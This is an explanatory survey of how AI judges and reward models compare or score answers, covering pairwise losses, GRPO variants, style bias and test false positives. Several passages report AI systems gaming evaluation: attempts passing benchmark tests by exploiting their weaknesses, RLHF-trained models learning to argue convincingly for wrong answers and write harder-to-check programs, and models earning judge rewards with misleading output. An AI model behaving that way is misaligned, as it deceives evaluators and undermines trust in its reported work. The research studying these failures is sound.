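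Extra candidates can make results worse if nobody filters them. In recursive self-aggregation, a model reads several of its earlier answers, writes a new one, and repeats this over several rounds. On LiveCodeBench, using 128 answers per round instead of 8 took about 16 times as much computation and lowered final accuracy by 6 points. On one problem, 5.8% of the first 128 answers tried to use a software tool that the test system did not support. The model kept copying this mistake from earlier answers, and by the final round 40% of answers contained it. When researchers rated the answers in groups of four after each round and kept only the better half, the mistake almost vanished, and final accuracy on that problem was 87% instead of 40%. With this filter, using more answers per round improved accuracy across the benchmark.

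Judges can also save computation by rating answers before they are finished. Buvanesh and colleagues stopped GPT-OSS-20B after every 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), up to four times. Each time, they had it estimate how likely each unfinished answer was to succeed and dropped the lowest-rated quarter. On LiveCodeBench, this method's peak accuracy was 10 points higher than that of the better of two other search methods, one using the model's confidence in its own tokens and the other using a separate judge trained on mathematics. On an easier set of AIME problems, the confidence method did about as well and needed no extra calls to judge unfinished answers.

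### Running checks instead of reading

In all these experiments, the judges only read the candidates or summaries of them. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an absolute judge that also runs checks. One AI model lists the task's requirements without seeing the attempt, so the attempt can't influence them. Other models inspect the files the agent left behind, run tests on them and review the results. A fixed rule turns the results into a verdict, and a requirement that the system can't check never counts as a pass.

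The team tested this on 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks with five recorded attempts each. The method got credit for choosing a successful attempt on 80 tasks, compared with 74 for Kwok and colleagues' paired ratings when the same AI model produced them. Kwok and colleagues had reported a result equivalent to about 78 tasks, using a different model and averaging scores over probabilities. The choice of attempt could affect the result only on the 36 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts, where the three results were 30, 24 and about 28.

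The test favoured the new system, so it was not an equal comparison of absolute and pairwise judgement. The new system could examine the result of each attempt, while the paired ratings relied on a record of the attempt. The scoring method also helped the new system. If several attempts tied for first place, the task counted as a success if any of them had passed, although a user who had to pick one might have picked a failure. The paired ratings rarely tied but were often very close together, with 139 of 180 scores between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

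Running checks can also reveal errors in the ground truth. Sun and colleagues report that their system found attempts that had passed the benchmark's tests by exploiting weaknesses in those tests. A judge that rejects such an attempt is right, but the benchmark counts the rejection as a mistake.

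## What do reward models gain or lose by learning from pairs when correctness is known?

Most of the judges in the previous experiments were general-purpose models following a prompt. A developer can also train a reward model to score answers. Each training example can be either one answer marked right or wrong, or two answers with a label showing which is better. A developer with an answer key can make both kinds, because any correct answer and any wrong answer to the same question form a pair.

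Pairwise comparisons and right-or-wrong labels come from different problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily specify, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. There was no answer key for a backflip, so nobody could have marked an attempt right or wrong. Instead, people watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or said that they couldn't compare them. Each choice took three to five seconds. The team found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than score them, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

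Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did have an answer key for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had a model write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, and labelled each solution by whether it reached the right number. They trained a verifier on these labels to estimate the probability that a new solution was correct, and the system returned the highest-scoring of 100 attempts. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Labelling took almost no work, so nobody needed to compare solutions. However, some solutions reached the right number by flawed reasoning, so the training data included false positives. The models in both studies were far weaker than current ones, so we can't tell from these early choices which kind of training example is better now.

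### The two losses

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. Let r(x, y) be the model's score for answer y to question x, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. For a pair in which y₁ is the better answer, the usual loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that y₁ wins. For a single answer with label c, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

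−c · log σ(r(x, y)) − (1 − c) · log(1 − σ(r(x, y))).

Here σ(r(x, y)) is the estimated probability that the answer is correct, so a score above zero means "probably correct".

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two answers' Bradley-Terry scores, so adding the same constant g(x) to both scores doesn't change it. This constant can differ from one question x to the next. Cross-entropy does depend on g(x). The table shows what happens when the scores of one correct and one wrong answer move up or down together. The last column adds the losses for the two answers.

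| Score of correct answer | Score of wrong answer | Pairwise loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.13 | 3.06 |
| −3 | −5 | 0.13 | 3.06 |

The pairwise loss is equally low in all three rows. Cross-entropy is low only in the first row, where zero separates the correct answer from the wrong one. Scores learned from pairs can therefore rank the answers to one question, but they do not provide a threshold for correctness. Christiano and colleagues noted that the position of their rewards was "underdetermined" for this reason, and shifted them to have an average of zero.

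Pairwise training ignores how hard a question is, which can also be an advantage. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A verifier that can only distinguish easy questions from hard ones can assign a probability of 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one. Its verdicts will be right 90% of the time, and its average cross-entropy will be 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a verifier that always gives 0.5. But it is useless for choosing among answers to the same question, because it scores them all equally. Its pairwise loss is therefore 0.69, the same as for the verifier that always gives 0.5. The pairwise loss falls only when the verifier learns to distinguish between answers to the same question, which is what best-of-N selection requires.

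### Questions that produce no pairs

A question can supply a correct-incorrect pair only if the model has answered it both correctly and incorrectly. If each of N answers is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that a question supplies no pair is

q^N + (1 − q)^N.

Training on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer can't use a question whose sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect. With eight independent answers, the chance of this is 0.8% if the model's success rate on the question is 50%, but 66% if it is 5% or 95%. If a developer has 1,000 questions, half with a 5% success rate and half with a 95% success rate, and labels eight answers to each, training on pairs discards on average about 660 questions and 5,300 of the 8,000 labels. With 100 answers per question, as in the experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, it would discard fewer than 1% of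 these questions. More answers don't help with a question that the model never gets right.

Eight wrong answers to the same question don't show which one a judge should prefer, so discarding them may not harm selection much. But they are examples of failure on the hardest questions, which a verifier needs if it will have to reject every candidate.

Pairing also changes how much weight each question gets in training. A question with k correct answers out of N supplies k(N − k) pairs, so one with four correct answers out of eight supplies 16 pairs and one with a single correct answer supplies seven. Unless the developer adjusts for this, questions of medium difficulty get the most weight. The 16 pairs contain no more information about correctness than the eight labels that produced them.

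One way to use the discarded labels is to pair a correct answer to one question with a wrong answer to another. The per-question constants then no longer cancel, because the difference in scores includes g(x₁) − g(x₂). With enough of these pairs, training can place all the questions on a common scale, leaving one unknown constant instead of one per question. However, the model can get many of the pairs right just by recognising which question is easier.

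### Are pairs necessary for learning an order?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, tested pairs in which the two responses answer different questions. The questions were chatbot requests from two data sets about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing "golden" reward model labelled the pairs in place of human annotators, with deliberate errors that were more common when two responses had similar scores. The same golden model then scored the responses that each new reward model chose out of 500, so the experiments measured agreement with another model rather than correctness.

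Reward models trained on pairs from different questions chose better responses than those trained on pairs from the same question. The advantage was largest when the responses to each question were similar in quality. This is partly because responses to different questions usually differ more in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes when comparing them. In one of the paper's examples, annotators label 67.5% of same-question pairs correctly. If the variance in average response quality between questions were three times the variance within a question, the same annotators would label 77.8% of different-question pairs correctly.

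This benefit should mostly disappear when correctness is known, because an answer key labels a nearly correct answer as reliably as a clearly wrong one. Mixed pairs would still use labels that same-question pairing discards, but these experiments did not measure how much that helps.

Sun and colleagues also argue that the pairwise loss is unnecessary for selection, since a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. They instead split every comparison into two examples, labelled the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trained an ordinary classifier on them. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry reward models, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the comparisons had the wrong label.

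Correctness labels can fall on either side of that 10% threshold. Tests for programming contests may well be accurate enough, but nearly 20% of the patches that had passed the original tests in SWE-bench Verified turned out to be wrong. The threshold may also be different for correctness labels, because this classifier's training data gives a correct answer a 0 when it loses to a more elegant correct answer, while an answer key would give it a 1. A classifier trained on real correctness labels avoids this confusion and might do better than the ones in these experiments. The reward models tested were small networks and decision trees that worked from numerical summaries of the text, so full language models may behave differently.

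Pairs may have an advantage when labels are scarce. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, small models trained on as few as 1,000 pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss matched or outperformed much larger prompted models. Models trained to predict numerical scores needed more data. The models placed political texts on scales such as negativity, which order texts without marking any as right or wrong.

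### When the labels come from a judge

If a developer can check only some of the answers, a person or an AI model has to label the rest, and the labels may depend on whether the judge rates answers singly or compares them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings from 1 to 7 and pairwise comparisons, with ties allowed, for the same chatbot responses. They then turned the ratings into preferences and checked whether they matched the direct comparisons. The table combines their published percentages for 42,000 pairs judged by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and 500 judged by people.

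| Ratings and comparisons | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same result | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Tied in one and not in the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Favoured opposite responses | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, but most of those disagreements involved a tie. Some of the rest is ordinary disagreement between annotators. The team found that one person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, people's ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. Changing the method therefore seems to have caused little more disagreement than changing the person.

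There was no answer key, so these figures can't show which method was more accurate. Annotators considered accuracy, coherence and harmlessness together, and could weigh them differently in the two tasks.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. The pairwise loss cannot use ties, so they trained the second model without the 47% of pairs that GPT-3.5-Turbo had judged equal. Each reward model then chose the best of 64 responses to each of 553 new requests. When people compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained model's choices won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's won 39.2%, against 33.9% for responses picked at random. When people rated the responses instead, the gains over random picks were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained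 model. The 0.7-point gap in ratings is well within chance, and the 5.9-point gap in win rates is only about twice its standard error. An evaluation may still favour the reward model whose training labels were collected the same way.

Ties were also the main problem in Landesberg's study of GPT-5 as a judge, where single scores tied in 67% of pairs in the main set of prompts. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, replacing the preferences implied by single scores with direct comparisons cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. It also raised the recovered gain (the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieved) from 21.1% to 61.2%. Direct comparison correctly ordered 78.5% of the 3,662 pairs that had tied on single scores but had different reference scores.

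The reference scores used as ground truth are proxies for general response quality, not correctness. Of the 7,000 pairs, 500 included a deliberately bad response, which made the recovered gain look larger.

The result reversed in a stricter test, where the judge had to choose the best of four responses. Comparing every pair recovered 12.3%, against 26.2% for scoring each response once, with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% against 79.8% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Comparing also used more than twice as much text. The samples are small, but the results are reason enough not to expect the large gain on single pairs to carry over to larger sets of candidates.

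Landesberg also examined 512 mathematics problems with known correct answers. Single scores recovered about 30% of the possible gain on these problems, but the study reports no corresponding result for comparisons, so its evidence for comparing comes entirely from general response quality. The study's judges also gave whole-number scores. A trained reward model's scores have many decimal places and almost never tie exactly, so breaking ties is not a reason to train it on pairs. Ties matter more at the labelling stage, where a judge that ties most pairs leaves few preferences for training with a pairwise loss.

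### Training one model to write and judge

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Singh and colleagues, who developed V1-Infer, also used reinforcement learning to train a single model to write programs and judge them. In their method, V1-PairRL, the model writes several programs for each problem and earns a reward of 1 for each one that passes all its tests. It also reads its own programs two at a time and gives each a score v between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for judging is the average over the two programs of

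1 − |v − y| if |v − y| is at most 0.2, and 0 otherwise.

The model receives a reward of 0.9 if it scores a correct program 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, but no reward if it scores them 0.7 and 0.3. It scores programs in pairs, but the reward compares each score with that program's own test results. The scores therefore keep a threshold for correctness, which they would not have under the Bradley-Terry loss.

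The team had to prevent two ways in which training could collapse. In the first, which they call the safe bet, the model gives every program a score of 0.5. Without the 0.2 limit, a score of v for a program that has probability p of being correct earns an average of

pv + (1 − p)(1 − v).

A score of 0.5 always earns 0.5, and if p is also 0.5, no other score earns more. A model that can't yet tell good programs from bad therefore loses nothing by scoring every program 0.5. With the limit, a score of 0.5 earns nothing and a score of 1 earns p, so the model has to move its scores well away from 0.5 to earn anything. But the limit makes the scores poor estimates of probability. A model that is 60% sure a program is correct earns 0.6 on average by scoring it 1, and nothing by scoring it 0.6.

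The second collapse involves both writing programs and judging them. If the judging examples include pairs of wrong programs, the model can earn easy rewards by writing empty programs and then correctly scoring them near zero. Singh and colleagues prevented this by using only pairs with at least one correct program. As a result, problems on which every attempt fails aren't used to train judging. The model also gets no training in rejecting both programs in a pair, which it will need to do on hard problems.

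To test whether judging in pairs helped, the team trained a second version, V1-PointRL, that judged one program at a time. It needed the same 0.2 limit to train stably. Both versions started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trained on the same 24,000 programming problems, with four programs and four judging calls per problem. When each model chose among 16 of its own programs, the paired version scored 6.5 and 6.8 percentage points higher on two versions of LiveCodeBench and 7.3 points higher on CodeContests.

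As in the team's other tests, the paired version read each program more often when choosing, four times on average compared with once for its twin. A fairer comparison is how often a single program was correct, because this involves no selection. On that measure, the paired version was about 6 points better than its twin on CodeContests, and 2.7 to 8.7 points better than a model trained only to write programs. Judging in pairs during training therefore seems to have improved the programs themselves. Extra practice may explain part of the difference, since in four judging calls the paired version gives eight scores, reading some programs more than once, while its twin gives only four.

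### When a wrong answer beats its group

Reinforcement learning can compare answers even when a judge scores each one separately. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for reasoning models, the model writes a group of answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

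If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer can never have a positive advantage, because the average is never below zero. Graded rewards remove this protection, as Garg, Zhang and colleagues point out in *CoRPO*. Their remedy is to stop the baseline, the number subtracted from each reward, from falling below the lowest reward that counts as correct:

baseline = max(group average, threshold).

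Suppose a judge scores answers out of 10, and an answer needs at least 8 to count as correct. The table shows the advantages for two groups of four answers. All four are wrong in the first group, and only the answer that scored 9 is correct in the second.

| Group | Score | Advantage with right-or-wrong rewards | Advantage with GRPO and scores | Advantage with CoRPO and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
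| All wrong | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −7 |
| | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −6 |
| | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −6 |
| | 5 | 0 | +2.5 | −3 |
| One correct | 1 | −0.25 | −3.25 | −7 |
| | 2 | −0.25 | −2.25 | −6 |
| | 5 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −3 |
| | 9 | +0.75 | +4.75 | +1 |

With GRPO and graded scores, the wrong answer that scored 5 becomes more likely in both groups, even when a correct answer is available. Right-or-wrong rewards avoid this, but the model then learns nothing from the first group, just as a question with only wrong answers gives no correct-incorrect pairs. CoRPO lets the model learn from that group without reinforcing any of its answers.

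Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a judge that read one correct and one incorrect response to a question and rated each −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward depended on how far the correct response's rating was above or below the other's. In one case, the judge rated the correct response −1 and the incorrect one 1, and received a reward of −1. The average reward in the group was −1.125, so GRPO gave this mistaken judgement an advantage of +0.125, while CoRPO, with a threshold of 0, gave it −1. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of all judgements were wrong but had a positive advantage.

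Preventing this had only a small effect on accuracy, as the table shows. The figures are averages over 16 attempts.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Programs | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Programs | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Programs | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the kind of problem it was trained on and slightly better on the other kind. Garg and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation, but one of the two gains is only 0.2 points. Reinforcing the best of several wrong answers may do little lasting harm if that answer is a step towards a correct one. As the model improves, the group average rises, and the same wrong answer gets a negative advantage. The harm would be greater if partial credit rewarded something that doesn't lead to a correct answer.

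Group-relative training suits reward models trained on pairs. Adding a constant to every reward for a question raises the group average by the same amount, so the arbitrary term g(x) cancels out of the advantages, as it does in the pairwise loss. It doesn't cancel with CoRPO's threshold, which needs a reward value that separates correct from incorrect answers for every question. A reward model trained only on pairs from the same question cannot provide one.

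## When does comparing reward style over correctness?

A judge who must choose between two answers will use whatever difference they can see. If one answer is correct and the other has an obvious mistake, the judge can choose based on correctness. If both are correct, or wrong in similar ways, the judge chooses based on something else, such as length, layout or a confident tone.

One extra term in the drift model shows how these distractor features affect a comparison. Let t be the advantage they give A over B. Then

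P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b + t)/√(2s_e²)).

Suppose s_e is 0.5, as before, and the worse answer has a more confident tone, which gives it an advantage of 0.5.

| True gap between the answers | Better answer wins if the tone is the same | Better answer wins if the worse one sounds more confident |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 98% |
| 1 | 92% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 36% |

Tone hardly matters when one answer is much better than the other, but it reverses the usual result when the gap is small. In the last row, taking the majority of several votes would make the wrong choice even more likely. If the two answers are equally good, the confident one wins 76% of the time.

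Absolute judgement can reward style too, since a judge who reads A alone may be just as impressed by its tone and raise its score by the same amount. Comparing does extra harm only if seeing the answers together increases t, or if separate scores are too coarse to register it. Wixted and Mickes's explanation of line-ups suggests how t could increase. A judge who ignores what two solutions have in common may have little left to compare except their style.

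A model trained to win comparisons will learn to do whatever wins them. Suppose it writes eight answers to a hard question and all of them are wrong. If it were rewarded only for correct answers, it would learn nothing from this group. But if each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, some wrong answers earn more than others, and training reinforces whatever the judge preferred about them. That may be a useful partial step or only a confident tone.

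### Answers matched in quality

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether comparing answers makes AI judges more vulnerable to distractor features. Each of their 400 prompts had a question and three formatting instructions. One prompt asked for an explanation of how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs, with certain keywords and some bullet points. A program could check whether an answer followed these instructions, so the ground truth didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

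GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three instructions, then rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges were told to consider only the formatting, so the right verdict on each original and its rewrite was a tie. The table shows how often each judge called a tie.

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 86.5% | 84.6% | 93.2% | 88.0% |
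| Comparing | 6.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.3% |

The judges could declare a tie when comparing answers but almost never did. Assertiveness was the most effective distractor for the two larger judges, while the smaller ones often preferred the wordier answer.

The high tie rates for separate scores probably overstate how well the judges resisted assertive answers. The team calculated each score by averaging the marks from 1 to 7, weighted by the probability the judge gave each mark. Two such averages are almost never identical, so the ties presumably come from whole-number scores. Kwok and colleagues found that a judge can give two attempts the same whole number while its probabilities favour one of them. A judge that slightly preferred assertive answers could therefore still have tied most of these pairs.

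Ties are also wrong when the answers differ. In Landesberg's study, comparing the pairs that had wrongly tied gave the right result 66.3% of the time when the real difference was small and 94.1% when it was large.

When two answers are equally good, someone who needs only one isn't harmed if the judge picks the more assertive. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also paired answers that followed every instruction with answers that broke one, two or all three. Without distractors, both comparisons and separate scores usually put the better answer first. When the team made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scores barely changed. Rounding can't explain this result, because a tie would not have put the better answer first.

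The team's second test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with chatbot answers that people have compared. For each pair of answers, the researchers recorded which one the judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer to add a distractor feature, and had the judge compare the pair again.

| Feature added to the losing answer | Verdicts reversed, separate scores | Verdicts reversed, comparing |
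|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordiness | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattery | 9.7% | 34.9% |

These figures measure how often the judge changed its verdict, not how often it was wrong. Some of the original verdicts may have been mistakes, and a neutral rewrite would probably have changed some verdicts too. Also, most MT-Bench questions are open-ended, so a more confident or detailed answer may sometimes deserve to win. The formatting test is better evidence about correctness.

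To test how this could affect a leaderboard, the team rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models to sound more assertive. Those models rose sharply when answers were compared in pairs and moved less when each answer was scored separately.

All four judges were open models that gave their verdicts without reasoning step by step. The team left out GPT models because they had helped write the answers, strongly favored one position in the prompt, and did not provide the probabilities the method needed. The formatting test also covered only visible rules, which a judge can check one at a time. Finding a false step in a proof is harder, and style might affect separate scores more there.

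### Misleading pairs and ordinary pairs

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found that the better method depends on where the pairs come from. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't, and 358 ordinary pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label. They developed the third method, PREPAIR, themselves.

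| Judge | Misleading pairs, scoring | Misleading pairs, comparing | Misleading pairs, PREPAIR | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

The scores in this table are probability-weighted averages that rarely tie, so rounding doesn't explain why scoring did better on misleading pairs or why comparing did better on ordinary ones. When comparing, GPT-3.5-Turbo was right on only 36% of misleading pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it tended to prefer the misleading answers. For GPT-4o, the gap between the two methods is only six pairs and could easily be due to chance.

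These figures also give a rough estimate of how common misleading pairs must be before scoring works better than comparing. GPT-4o-mini loses 10.0 points by comparing on misleading pairs and gains 4.2 on ordinary ones, so scoring is better overall if more than about 30% of pairs are misleading. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the thresholds are about 43%, 59% and 66%. The share of misleading pairs among ordinary answers may well be below these thresholds, but it is likely to rise if a developer trains a model to win comparisons.

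The judges often described the worse answer's weaknesses correctly but chose it anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 accurately described those weaknesses. In one case, the task was to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose a long list of applications over a single worked example about a robot vacuum cleaner, and praised the list for its breadth.

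With PREPAIR, the judge analyses each answer without seeing the other, then uses both analyses to compare the answers. With this method, GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged the list as going beyond the instruction and chose the single example. Asking for step-by-step reasoning during an ordinary comparison did not help these GPT judges. Asking for separate analyses while both answers were visible helped, but usually less than PREPAIR did, so much of the benefit seems to come from hiding each answer while the other is analysed.

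PREPAIR requires an extra call to analyze each answer, but the judge can reuse that analysis in every comparison, so eight solutions need only eight analyses for all 28 pairs. On MT-Bench, the method was about as accurate as ordinary comparison for two of the four GPT judges and about 3 points worse for the other two, so the protection can slightly reduce accuracy when answers are not misleading.

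### Do newer judges resist style better?

Judges that reason before giving a verdict seem less easily distracted. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a model's verdicts on difficult chat pairs were 5 to 12 percentage points more consistent under various bias tests when it reasoned first. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models were more robust on factual questions. But phrases that imitate careful reflection could sway them, which was a new weakness.

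Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether comparing answers still makes judges easier to distract. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) paired 250 correct Lean proofs with incorrect ones. Some of the incorrect proofs were long and looked sophisticated, and others had comments defending their false reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the correct proof in 70.1% of pairs when it scored each proof separately and in 59.8% when it compared them. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.2 were 48.9% and 39.7%.

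However, a comparison counted as correct only if the judge was right in both orders, which is a stricter test. If Opus was right in both orders on 59.8% of pairs, its average accuracy in a single order could be from 59.8% to 79.9%, depending on how often it was right in exactly one. Its 70.1% for scoring is in the middle of that range. The corresponding range for GPT-5.2 is 39.7% to 69.9%, and its figure for scoring counts every tie as a failure. Either method could therefore be more accurate. Opus also wrote the errors it later judged, which may have affected its results.

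*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of speech judges, gives clearer evidence that comparisons can reveal a preference for style. Changing a recording's volume had no significant effect on the scores Google's Gemini 3.1 gave each recording separately. When the model compared recordings, the quieter version lost and the louder one won. Volume doesn't change what a speaker says, so the model's comparisons reflected a real difference that should not have counted.

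*PersEvalBench* (2026) found that comparing can also help judges recognize differences that should count. It has 403 pairs of chatbot responses, in which one response appropriately uses what the chatbot knows about a user and the other doesn't. Scoring the responses separately from 1 to 5 ranked the appropriate one higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied the two in 35.9%. Breaking ties at random would raise accuracy to about 81%, compared with 89.0% for direct comparison.

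Some preferences in close comparisons are also noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models gave pairs of answers nearly equal scores on average. When asked to compare the answers, they still picked a winner, but often picked a different one when researchers repeated the question.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias towards long answers varied between model families, so a correction that works for one company's model may not work for another's.

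### Confident mistakes and human judges

Style sways people too, even when they judge answers in absolute terms. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked AI models to answer in an authoritative or cautious tone. One group of paid annotators rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5, and another marked whether it contained particular kinds of error. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each kind of error more carefully themselves.

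Annotators missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the models' normal tone, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. A judge who relied on the annotators would have penalised the more accurate answers.

The annotators saw two answers at a time but rated each and marked its errors separately, so the results show that absolute judgement can be biased, although seeing the other answer may have contributed. In a separate test, when the researchers showed annotators an answer to a different question, they marked more factual errors in it, although its facts were no less true. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of specific points.

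Factual errors affected overall ratings less than refusals to answer did, and the ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed. This may be partly because better answers justify more confidence. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with human preferences, was more assertive than other models whose answers got similar ratings. They treat this as preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways too.

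### Training against a fallible judge

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for human approval makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. They used programming problems with extensive tests, and questions about long passages where the model had to choose between two options and argue for its choice. They trained small models with three different rewards.

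For the passages, one reward model was trained on people's comparisons of chatbot answers, and another was trained to imitate people's judgements of individual answers and arguments. For the programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

After training, 35 people judged the passage answers and 10 students judged the programs. In all three experiments, they looked at one output at a time and decided whether it was correct, with a limit of three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Only one experiment used comparisons, as training data for the reward model.

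| Task | Basis of the training reward | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions | Comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passage questions | Judgements of single answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after the models were trained, but accuracy barely improved. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so an increase in difficult questions can't explain the change in those rates. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the later outputs, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained models had learned to argue more coherently for wrong answers, and to write programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but were harder to read.

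The rise was almost the same for the two passage rewards, at 23.5 points with comparisons and 24.1 with judgements of single answers. This suggests the main problem was training against an unreliable judge rather than using comparisons. When the team rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their answers misled people far less. The models were small and from 2023, so the size of the effect may differ for current ones.

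Training against a judge that reasons can fail in the same way. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) trained models on general requests and used a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check the results. When the training judge didn't reason, the model's rewards kept rising while its scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell. With a reasoning judge, both rose, but the model was earning high scores with misleading output instead of good answers. The pattern was the same whether the judge scored answers separately or compared them. An evaluation by another AI judge can therefore miss the problem, even if that judge is stronger than the one used in training.

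### False positives in tests

A confident tone doesn't affect test results, but a system can still exploit gaps in the tests, even without being trained to do so. If a model keeps writing programs until one passes, that program may contain a mistake the tests miss.

Suppose each program is correct with probability q, every correct program passes, and a wrong one passes with probability f. The first program to pass is then correct with probability

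q/(q + (1 − q)f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. If f is 0.1 and q is 0.05, a passing program is correct only 34% of the time. A stronger model that is right half the time on its first attempt does better without any tests, however many attempts the weaker model makes.

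Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in practice. They had models of different strengths write programs for two sets of simple problems, accepted the programs that passed the original tests, and checked those programs with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models produced more false positives, which passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

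Extra attempts can also lower the overall score when wrong programs are heavily penalized. Suppose a correct program earns 1 point, a wrong one that passes loses 4, and submitting nothing earns 0. Submitting a passing program is then worthwhile only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct. Suppose also that half the problems are easy (q = 0.9), half are hard (q = 0.01), and f = 0.05 for both.

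| Maximum attempts per problem | Average points, easy problems | Average points, hard problems | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.19 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.96 | −0.36 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.97 | −3.15 | −1.09 |

The model solves most easy problems on its first attempt, so nearly all later attempts are on hard problems, where a passing program is usually wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. With these penalties for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they show, even if computing time was free. With higher penalties, it was sometimes better not to try at all.

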